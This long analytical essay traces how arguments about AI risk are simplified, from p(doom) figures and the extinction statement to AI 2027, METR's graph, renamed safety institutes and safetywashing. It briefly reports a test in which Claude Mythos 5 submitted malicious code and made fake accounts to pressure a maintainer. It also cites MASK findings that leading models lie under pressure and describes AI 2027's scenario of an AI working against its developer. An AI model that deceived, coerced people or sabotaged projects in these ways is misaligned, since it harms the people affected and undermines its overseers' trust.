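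People who work on AI also disagree about the paperclip example. In January 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay on the dangers of AI, from which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes the phrase "country of geniuses". Amodei objected to what he saw as a hidden assumption in older arguments, that an AI would pursue a single narrow goal with total focus. Anthropic's researchers had found that real models are psychologically much more complex. Yudkowsky replied that the number of goals makes no difference, because a superintelligence that wanted paperclips and staples would do as much damage as one that wanted only paperclips. He had used one goal because it was easier to explain.

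Yudkowsky is right if every goal is a quantity that the machine tries to maximize. But his reply does not address Amodei's other point, that today's models do not seem to pursue any goal so single-mindedly.

Retellings also leave out what Bostrom recommended. His 2003 paper ends by suggesting that the safest course is to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", although people now use the paperclip machine as a reason not to build it. He thought superintelligence would probably come eventually and could protect people from other dangers, such as advanced nanotechnology. By 2014 he had become much warier of building it quickly.

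### p(doom)

"p(doom)" is short for the probability that AI leads to disaster. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) connects the term with a survey of machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level AI could result in outcomes such as human extinction. The term omits that the 5% applies only if human-level AI exists, and that the outcomes could include disasters that some people survive.

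Shane Legg's 2011 estimate of 5% to 50% was a very wide range, but he specified the outcome, the deadline and the condition, all of which are missing from a p(doom) figure given on its own.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Maya and Tom agree on the following:

- If governments agree to restrain AI, the chance that somebody builds superintelligence is 10% by 2040 and 40% by 2100. Without an agreement, it is 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2100.
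- If somebody builds it, there is a 30% chance that people permanently lose control.
- If people lose control, there is a 50% chance that everyone soon dies.

Multiplying these together gives eight figures that somebody could reasonably call p(doom):

| What counts as doom | By 2040 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies, with an agreement | 1.5% | 6% |
| Everyone dies, without an agreement | 7.5% | 13.5% |
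| People lose control, with an agreement | 3% | 12% |
| People lose control, without an agreement | 15% | 27% |

Maya counts any permanent loss of control by 2100 and assumes governments do nothing, so she says 27%. Tom counts only extinction by 2040 and assumes an agreement, so he says 1.5%. Her figure is 18 times his, although they agree on every probability in the list.

They might still differ after settling on a definition. Suppose both now mean extinction by 2040, whatever governments do. Maya thinks an agreement has a 10% chance, which gives her

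0.1 × 1.5% + 0.9 × 7.5% = 6.9%.

Tom thinks it has a 90% chance, which gives him

0.9 × 1.5% + 0.1 × 7.5% = 2.1%.

This is a real disagreement, but about politics rather than AI. Tom's figure could also do harm. It is low because he expects governments to act, but an official who hears only "about 2%" may conclude that she does not need to act.

Disagreements about AI have many parts. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. A typical argument had five premises, and 76% of the conclusions depended on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, an optimist, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both considered extinction unacceptable and agreed about what AI could currently do. They disagreed about how fast it would improve and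 whether people could recover from a failure. New evidence could bear on either question, but a listener could not identify these questions from the two men's p(doom) figures.

A rough figure is enough for some purposes. The philosopher Huw Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit for a risk to the whole species. Tom's 1.5% is 150,000 times as high. Anyone who accepts Price's limit should take the danger seriously whether they use Tom's figure or Maya's. But someone choosing what to do about it needs to know how much each policy would lower the risk. In the example, an agreement cuts the risk of extinction by 2040 to a fifth of what it would otherwise be, and nobody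 could learn that from Tom's or Maya's single figure.

### The extinction statement

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement in which leading AI scientists and company heads called on the world to make reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a priority, together with preventing nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers to whole societies.

The sentence does not misrepresent the longer arguments, but it leaves out most of them. It does not mention how AI might cause extinction, how likely that is, or when it might happen. Someone who feared that terrorists would use AI to make a virus could sign it alongside someone who feared an AI that would kill everyone in order to make more paperclips. That helped the organisers show how many experts were worried, because the signatories did not have to agree on anything else.

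The one-sentence statement also leaves out what anyone should do. Sam Altman signed it, but he did not sign the letter the Future of Life Institute had published two months earlier, which called for a six-month pause. A company head could sign the statement and carry on as before, because almost any plan, including building superintelligence first, can count as a way of reducing the risk.

The Center had more specific ideas and helped draft SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing and made companies liable for some harms. OpenAI opposed the bill, so Altman's signature had been a poor guide to which laws his company would accept. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

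The statement's comparison with nuclear war concerns how much attention the danger deserves. It does not imply that AI works like a bomb or that governments should treat it like one. Someone who reads it that way could conclude either that AI needs international oversight or that countries should race to build it. The week before the statement appeared, OpenAI's leaders had suggested that superintelligence might eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The following year, the US-China Commission used the Manhattan Project as its model for a race, though it probably did not get the idea from the statement.

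The sentence caught on among politicians. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, note that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated its warning to the European Parliament in September 2023. Price adds that people in the White House and Downing Street were discussing the risk before the British government held its AI Safety Summit that November. ChatGPT had already made politicians pay attention to AI, so the statement doesn't fully explain their interest. But it was short enough for a politician to repeat in full, as von der Leyen did.

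### Do extinction warnings distract people from present harms?

Many critics thought politicians were hearing too much about extinction. A June 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It also argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that the wonderful stories in Bostrom's and Max Tegmark's books make the subject easy to talk about, but that the greatest risk may lie elsewhere.

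Hoes and Gilardi tested part of this criticism in 2024 with three online experiments on 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone.

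The participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. On a scale of 1 to 5, the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third was no longer significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the large number of hypotheses they tested. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, these ratings should have fallen.

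One result supported the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a scale of 1 to 10. After correction, this just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051, against 0.05). In the third and largest experiment, the effect disappeared, and every group, including the one that had just read about extinction, considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

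This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. It is weaker evidence about the news as a whole. The control group read nothing, but in a newspaper an article about extinction may replace one about biased software. Hoes and Gilardi also measured opinions right after one short reading session, so they could not observe the effect of years of coverage.

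Hoes was more cautious in a University of Zurich summary, which says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. On social media, she wrote more bluntly that people prioritise current threats over "sci-fi doom". The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* accepted her finding but called that phrase totally inappropriate. It added that, if anything, her wording showed a bias against her own result.

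The critics often worry mainly about governments and companies, which the experiments did not study. Bareis and colleagues report the objection that debates about uncontrollable AI use up intellectual, regulatory and material resources that could be better used elsewhere. A legislature has limited time, so this could be true even if no voter is distracted. Price replies that rules for AI must address both kinds of risk, and that early decisions about the technology may limit later choices.

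In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) go further, arguing that apocalyptic stories present AI as a single independent agent, which draws attention away from the companies that make it and paralyses efforts to deal with the harm it does now. They also think company heads gain from such warnings, since a product that could destroy civilisation must be very powerful. This would give companies a plausible reason to exaggerate, but it does not show that the warnings are wrong.

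Their own examples fit the experiments better than the idea of paralysis. They describe protesters carrying both pictures of killer robots and figures on chatbots' water use. They also report that San Francisco and New York State have temporarily halted data centre construction, partly because of the strain on land and energy. People evidently kept objecting to immediate harms after years of hearing about extinction.

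### AI 2027

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published the scenario "AI 2027" with Scott Alexander and three others. In it, an American company uses AI to automate its research, and its systems become superintelligent around the end of 2027. The company then finds signs that its best system is working against it. In one ending, the company carries on because it fears losing to China, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and rebuilds the system so that people can understand it, and most people end up very well off.

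The title "AI 2027" includes the year but doesn't mention either of the scenario's endings. The authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for superintelligence to arrive, but they did not think it was more likely than not to arrive by then. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, and smaller chances in each later year. Her most likely year is 2027, but she thinks there is a 70% chance that AGI will arrive after that. Kokotajlo's own median when the scenario came out was 2028, and the other authors' medians were mostly later. They noted on the website that their medians were somewhat later than the scenario's timeline.

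Readers notice a year in a title more than a caveat in a note, so hedge drift happened to AI 2027 without a chain of retellings. By November 2025 Kokotajlo was saying "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty, and the next month he and his coauthors published a new model with later dates. Some newspapers treated this as an expert postponing the end of the world. In 2026 the team moved its estimates earlier again as AI improved quickly. Good forecasters should revise in both directions when evidence changes, but because the title stayed the same, each revision looked like an admission of failure.

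Academic readers also simplified the scenario. El Louadi (2025) writes in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that "AI 2027" and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* both assert that superintelligence will "almost certainly" destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. But one of the two endings of "AI 2027" is good, and the book's title begins with "if" and gives no date.

Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, describes both endings, but compares the writing about AGI to a religious prophecy of a godlike machine arriving in 2027. He thinks the scenario's curves give an "illusion of precision" and puts the chance of AGI by 2027, or even 2041, at approximately zero. This forecast is bolder than any the scenario's authors made. Lindsay supports it mostly with claims about what machines lack, such as the ability to care about anything, and less with evidence about how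 quickly they are improving.

The scenario's most powerful known reader is JD Vance, the US vice president. In a May 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the *New York Times*, he said he had read it and worried about this sort of thing. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause, and Americans could end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI.

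Vance had read more than the title, and he admitted he was unsure. But in the ending where people die, the characters give fear of China as their reason for carrying on. That ending was meant as a warning against this reasoning, which Vance seems to have found persuasive. The interview does not show that he got the reasoning from the scenario. Politicians in Washington had been making the same argument for years, and he might have given the same answer without reading the scenario.

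### METR's graph

A graph can also work as a slogan. In March 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published one that people now use as shorthand for how fast AI is improving. METR's researchers timed skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

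METR's time horizon measures tasks by how many hours a person would need to do them. In the short version, this becomes a claim that AI can now work on its own for that many hours, though a model may finish the same task in minutes. The horizon also describes tasks with clear instructions and results that are easy to check. Much ordinary work has neither, so a model with a four-hour horizon cannot necessarily do whatever an office worker does in a morning.

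People also tend to forget that a model fails half the time on tasks at the length of its horizon. If a project consists of five tasks of that length, and failing any of them ruins it, the model has about a 3% chance (0.5⁵) of completing the project. When METR required an 80% success rate instead of 50%, the horizon of the best model in the original study fell from about an hour to about 15 minutes.

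The points on the graph look more exact than they are. METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, but the 95% confidence interval ran from under two hours to more than twenty. METR had too few very long tasks to measure such a capable model well. In January 2026 Thomas Kwa, one of the study's main authors, published a clarification explaining that a horizon is not the length of time a model can work alone, that it differs greatly between kinds of work, and that people should not read much into small differences between models.

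Ignoring the graph for these reasons would also be a mistake. If METR had overestimated every horizon by a factor of two, the line would be just as steep, and models would reach any given horizon only seven months later than it shows. The trend is therefore much more reliable than any single point. "AI 2027" relied on the trend for its forecast, where the speed of improvement mattered more than whether a particular model's horizon was two hours or four. It still had to assume that the trend would continue and that success at METR's tasks would carry over to AI research.

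### When a slogan is accurate

Most people will never read *Superintelligence*, so without a slogan they would often hear nothing at all. Price thinks the principle about large but unlikely disasters gets overlooked partly because it has no catchy name. Scientists and journalists all know the phrase "correlation is not causation", which reminds them of a mistake and lets others hold them to account for it. He proposes "Big bang, low bar" to do the same for risk, though he would welcome a better phrase.

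His slogan leaves out the problem that, if the possible disaster is large enough, the principle seems to forbid almost anything, however far-fetched the danger. Price responds by relying on the expertise of the people who raise the concern, and he points out that their estimates for AI are far from tiny. The slogan omits this response too, but readers can still learn the right question to ask from it.

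*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is the best example of a slogan that conveys what its authors mean. Lindsay quotes a longer version from Yudkowsky, in which everyone's death is the "most likely result" of building superintelligence "under anything remotely like the current circumstances". The title leaves out both "most likely" and the condition about current circumstances. Without that condition, a reader might think that nobody could ever build superintelligence safely, which Yudkowsky does not believe. But he thinks today's methods are nowhere near good enough, so restoring the condition would not change what he wants people to do now. Someone who has seen only the cover can tell that the authors want nobody to build it.

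The title is shorter than the extinction statement but conveys more of the argument, because it includes a cause and makes the recommendation obvious. It is also much harder to sign, because a company head who agreed with it would have to stop.

An accurate slogan may still fail to move people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public action because people avoid thinking about their own deaths, find exponential growth hard to imagine, and see little connection between extinction and their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people, and the results supported the view that concern rises when a message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Some of the researchers work for campaign organisations, so they may be more willing than others to change the subject to whatever persuades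 people. A campaign about jobs could win more support for regulating AI, but its supporters might be satisfied with a law that protects jobs and does nothing to prevent extinction.

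## How have companies and governments used the language of AI safety for other ends?

The terms "safety", "alignment" and "superintelligence" lost meaning as companies and governments applied them to other things or replaced them with similar words. A new name does not always mean that the work has changed, so the names have to be compared with mandates, budgets and published results.

### Safety becomes security

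Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Its stated goal, quoted in eWeek, was to "explore all the risks". In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team on criminal misuse and ruled out a focus on "bias or freedom of speech". It also quoted Kyle as saying that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, he said the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on" (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

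The UK AI Security Institute set out to explore all the risks, so excluding bias narrowed its mandate, whatever its staff were doing in practice. But it continued to address the danger that Bostrom and Yudkowsky described. Kyle's statement mentions risks that come "from the models themselves", and in July 2025 the institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. It also kept publishing uncomfortable results. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test and had made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

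The work of the US AI Safety Institute began to change before the institute was renamed. *WIRED* reported in March 2025 that its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had removed "AI safety" from the skills it wanted from outside partners and asked them to help reduce "ideological bias". In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), he wanted it to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. NIST (2025) described it as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing.

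"Demonstrable" is an awkward standard for warnings about machines that nobody has built yet. But NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* notes that a group testing models for national security risks, which began under the institute's old name, was still expanding in May 2026. The institute's funding also hardly changed. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024, and it still gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

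The centre's serious problems came a year after it was renamed. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that it had stopped publishing its evaluations and had no permanent leader. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months. Two former officials said anonymously that the White House had asked the staff to report to it informally. Critics fear this could soften findings the industry dislikes, while others think the centre might gain influence and money.

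Some work still reaches the public through companies. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a test of chemistry risks that Scale AI published in October. But the more serious change came when the reports stopped. Anyone who judged the centre by its name would have worried most in June 2025 and might have missed that change.

### From Bletchley to Delhi

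Governments shifted the focus of their AI summits away from safety. According to TIME, the meetings began as a place to coordinate action against threats from advanced AI. At Bletchley Park in 2023, 28 countries and the European Union declared that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, where JD Vance said that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

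The AI Impact Summit in Delhi a year later drew 300,000 people, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). The summit's final text, published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), does not contain the word "safety". Its section on "Secure and Trusted AI" recognises a voluntary "Trusted AI Commons" for sharing tools and tests. *AI Impact Summit Raises India’s Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), a note by the consultancy DGA Group, reports that negotiators had renamed a proposed "AI Safety Commons", apparently the same project.

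The United States endorsed the Delhi summit's text after refusing to sign the one in Paris. Amba Kak helps run the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. She took the US endorsement as a sign that the agenda was "AI-industry approved", according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*.

Industry influence is only one possible explanation for the new agenda. Most of the 89 countries and organisations that endorsed the declaration have no frontier lab to restrain. Brookings attributes the agenda partly to their fear that high costs, regulation or unsuitable products will shut them out of AI. They could understand the warnings and still care more about something else. Scientists also kept working on safety alongside the summit, where Yoshua Bengio presented a new International AI Safety Report. But governments can ignore a scientific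 report, presented at what Brookings calls a trade show, more easily than a danger they have declared themselves.

### Alignment becomes good behaviour

People who warned about AI risk called an AI aligned if its goals matched what people intended and it kept those goals even when it was powerful enough to resist correction. Companies needed something they could measure in a chatbot. In 2021 Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic proposed that an aligned assistant is helpful, honest and harmless. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) cites a survey that found the leading companies now work with much the same three aims.

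Chalkidis and Søgaard also searched for safety topics in the technical documents for seven families of models, published between 2022 and 2025. Companies regularly discussed discrimination, harmful content, misuse and factual errors, but rarely discussed the danger that people might become addicted to chatbots or lose skills by relying on them. The search did not include loss of control, so it cannot show how much attention that received. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that companies choose topics that the law covers, that customers care about, and that researchers can easily detect. A model's hidden goals are much harder to detect than an insult, because a polite answer doesn't reveal the goal behind it.

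Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence of alignment in the original sense. Bostrom's pi calculator could score very well on helpfulness and harmlessness for as long as it found cooperation useful.

In July 2025 Trump added a political test by ordering federal agencies to buy only language models that were "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. These are reasonable requirements for a product the government uses, but a model could be perfectly fair to both parties and still have goals nobody chose. Because "alignment" is used in several senses, it is also hard to know what Hegseth meant by accepting "imperfect alignment". An official who thinks alignment means good manners or political balance will see little danger in having less of it.

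### Superintelligence becomes a product

Meta named its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025 and put Alexandr Wang, the former head of Scale AI, in charge. The next month Mark Zuckerberg promised "personal superintelligence" that would help people pursue their own goals. He added that it would raise "novel safety concerns".

Microsoft's AI chief, the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, kept more of the warning. When he announced a team to build "humanist superintelligence" that November, he admitted that nobody had a reassuring answer for how to contain such a system. He proposed building limited systems, such as one for medical diagnosis. But a system that surpasses people only in medicine is not superintelligence as Bostrom defined it, so Suleyman avoided some of the danger by applying the name to something safer.

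In July 2025 Trump said he disliked the name "artificial anything", as Hendrix (2026) recounts in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* On 29 September 2026 he signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), instructing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The US safety centre got its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

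*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the order's definition, which comes from an existing law on AI. It covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives", so it includes spam filters. The definition also assumes that people set the objectives, a step that Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought might go wrong.

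The government's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* states that "America is in a race for Super Intelligence", but President Trump's order applies that term to all AI, which America has had for decades. If Congress banned superintelligence, as Senator Bernie Sanders has called for, an official using the order's definition would think all AI was banned. That definition may change, since Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal one.

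Some people are resisting the new name. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", and Representative Ted Lieu said Congress would use "SI" only for a model at or near superintelligence in the older sense. Trump's reasons for the change seem to have little to do with the warnings, so the new name is hardly a distortion of Bostrom's argument. But it does make that argument harder to explain to an official. Trump came close to making the argument in December, when he said that the technology "might be too super" and that people had to be a little careful.

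Wang gave a fuller warning at about the same time. He wrote that he could hardly imagine people keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". He was then running a division named after superintelligence, which such a process might produce.

### Borrowed words in defence

Khlaaf and West (2025), two researchers at the AI Now Institute, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that the language of AI safety has itself made people less safe. They start from how engineers treat other dangerous technologies, where somebody first has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed that nuclear power should cause at most 100 deaths a year per million people. He thought that experts in a democracy should estimate the risk and let others decide whether to accept it.

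Engineers then write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets the limit for a particular use in a particular setting. Under one common scale, the strictest limit allows a safety system to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed, and the loosest allows up to one failure in ten.

AI companies have adopted the term "safety case" but use it more loosely. Khlaaf and West object that Google DeepMind's framework uses safety cases to set targets, although a safety case is supposed to show that a system meets a target someone else has set. Other companies make claims, such as that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", without giving a number or defining catastrophe. A defence official who reads "safety case" may assume that the system has met the usual military standard.

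The gap between the two meanings is large. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, testers need about 30,000 trials without a single failure, because

0.9999³⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

The trials also have to resemble real use. Companies rely heavily on red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful answers from a model. Red-teaming is good for finding failures, but it cannot establish how often a model would fail on a battlefield.

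Khlaaf and West also blame the new vocabulary for Vance's remark in Paris, which dismissed safety as hand-wringing. In the same speech he called for "reliable power plants", which depend on safety engineering. They think he could dismiss safety because AI companies had detached the word from that engineering.

Khlaaf and West are persuasive about the misuse of safety terms but less so about who misused them. They treat people who fear extinction and people who want to beat China as nearly one group, "AI technologists", though Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman wrote their race model to discourage racing. The evidence that borrowed terms changed a military decision is also weak. Khlaaf and West point to a Pentagon task force that used general capability tests instead of established defence methods, but the task force might have done so whatever the companies called their tests. Hegseth accepted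 more risk openly and had no need to disguise it as safety.

### Safetywashing

A company can also present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues tested for this in *Safetywashing* (2024). They combined dozens of language models' results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model, using the weighted average that best captured the differences between models. They then checked how closely scores on each safety benchmark tracked these capability scores.

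Scores on several safety benchmarks closely followed models' general capability. For a widely used test of truthfulness and another of moral judgement, the correlation was about 0.8, where 1 would mean that the safety and capability rankings matched exactly. A company could train a larger model, see its truthfulness score rise, and announce a safety advance without having done any safety research. Measures of bias, however, had only a weak relation to capability, and on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models were rated more dangerous.

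Ren and his colleagues wanted safety researchers to focus on problems that don't go away as models become more capable. The other benchmarks can still be useful despite their correlation with capability, since a medical chatbot that makes fewer mistakes is safer for patients. But a problem that shrinks as models improve needs less help from safety researchers. Chalkidis and Søgaard found that factual accuracy, misinformation, discrimination and hate speech were the main safety topics at leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025, so some of what counts as safety research may address such problems.

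In 2025 Ren and others followed up with *The MASK Benchmark*, which measures a model's honesty separately from its accuracy. They first asked a model a neutral question to find out what it believed, then pressured it to say something else. Larger models knew more but were not more honest, and leading models often lied. An older test that scored only whether answers were true would have missed this.

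### Are the warnings advertising?

Many critics think AI companies' warnings about risk are a sales technique. The suspicion dates from at least February 2019, when OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version because people might use it to produce fake news and spam. Newspapers called it too dangerous to release. Two graduate students soon built a copy, and in November OpenAI released the full model, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had gained enormous publicity from the announcement, but it had also described the decision as an experiment in responsible publication, and such precautions sometimes turn out to be unnecessary.

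Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 looked similar. The company said it would not release the model to everyone because it was so good at finding software flaws, and gave selected organisations access so they could repair their systems first. Exclusivity is also good marketing, but this time outsiders could confirm much of the claim. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) that Mythos Preview was the first model to beat its small test network, and that two OpenAI models have now beaten its hardest one.

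*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes how the same model, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures that experts had examined for two years. HAWK's designers, who had no reason to help Anthropic sell anything, withdrew their proposal the next day.

Anthropic's securities filing is harder to judge. In an amended version from November 2026, the company said it had met its own policy's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Companies can be sued for misleading investors, so a statement in a filing deserves more weight than one in a blog post. But lawyers also list even remote risks in filings to protect the company if something goes wrong. The prediction that Anthropic's models will soon accelerate its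 research is also good news for shareholders, even though it alarms people who fear a loss of control.

### Are they a bid for favourable rules?

David Sacks, Trump's adviser, wrote in October 2025 that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that he also called Amodei's pacing proposals "regulatory capture". Regulatory capture happens when an industry turns regulation to its own advantage, for example through rules so expensive that only large companies can afford to follow them. Sacks has invested in AI companies himself, so he is not neutral, but the strategy he describes is familiar.

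Technology companies had the opportunity to use the language of AI safety for their own ends. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) studied six Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024 and found that the 21 witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. At the first hearing, Sam Altman proposed a government agency that would license the most powerful models. Licensing would have suited OpenAI, which could afford a licence. But in May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous". A company that wanted licences to keep out competitors, or thought them necessary for safety, would have kept asking for them.

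Anthropic's record fits Sacks's accusation poorly in one respect. In 2025 it endorsed SB 53, a California law that makes developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The law's heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a group that includes Anthropic but almost no start-ups. Anthropic also opposed the proposed ten-year ban on state regulation. It asked for amendments that weakened SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 outright, and its president, Greg Brockman, later helped fund a political group that campaigned against the sponsor of a similar law in New York.

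If companies warned about AI risk to get protective federal rules, they have not yet succeeded. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and according to ABC News his administration has not said how it will check whether they comply. This approach suits companies that dislike regulation, whether or not their warnings were sincere.

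### Telling a sincere warning from a useful one

A warning by itself reveals little about motive, because a cynical company has nearly as much reason to issue one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sincere company would warn the public with probability 0.9 and a cynical one with probability 0.8. Someone who began with even odds that a company was sincere, and then heard its warning, should raise her estimate only to

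0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%.

Now suppose that the company gives up a profitable release, which a sincere one would do with probability 0.5 and a cynical one with probability 0.1. Starting again from even odds, her estimate should rise to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 83%.

A sacrifice is weaker evidence that a company's warnings are sincere if the company gave up little. Holding back Mythos Preview counts for less if the publicity brought in more customers than the delay lost, and support for a law counts for less if the company already does what the law requires. Private documents are also useful evidence, since a company that warns the public but reassures its own engineers is probably not sincere. In OpenAI's early emails, Musk and his colleagues discussed the danger of AI when they did not expect anyone else to read it, which suggests their concern was sincere, but the same emails also show them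 using their moral position to compete.

Musk and his colleagues could do both because a warning can be both sincere and profitable. The motive for a warning doesn't determine whether it is true. HAWK's flaw was real whatever Anthropic hoped to gain by announcing it, and OpenAI may have been sincere about GPT-2 and still have overestimated its danger.

Senators should want someone outside Anthropic to test its models and publish the results, whether they think the company is exaggerating or believe everything it says. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to put the American testing centre into law and authorise its funding. By then the White House was working on a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, which it finished in August. In September, CBS News' *White House framework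 for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the public still had not seen it.

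## Do ideas that spread faster arrive less intact?

OpenAI's founders announced their project 17 months after Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. The US-China Commission asked Congress for a race to AGI five months after Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*. Both the founders and the commission left out important conditions from the original arguments. Haste alone doesn't explain these omissions, because in 2023 the Biden administration turned a different idea about dangerous AI into a federal rule in under four months and kept most of the caveats.

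### Computing thresholds

Computing thresholds were meant to identify the models most likely to be dangerous by how much computation went into training them. A threshold is a number of arithmetical operations used in training, above which special rules apply. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at its full rated speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. Ten thousand of these chips would need about a year to reach 10²⁶ operations.

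Models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. A company can estimate how much computation it will use before it starts training, and its cloud provider can check the figure without seeing trade secrets. Computation on this scale is also expensive, so the rules apply to rich companies but not to most academics and start-ups.

Heim and Koessler also acknowledge that computation is a crude guide to what a model can do and an even cruder one to the risk it poses. They want regulators to use a threshold only as a first filter, to decide which companies must notify the government and test their models. Which safeguards a model needs would then depend on the test results.

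*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 6 July 2023) made an early case for such rules. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear in a model without warning, that safeguards on a released model can fail, and that abilities spread quickly once someone has developed them. They wanted governments to set safety standards, make developers register and report, and enforce the standards, perhaps through licences.

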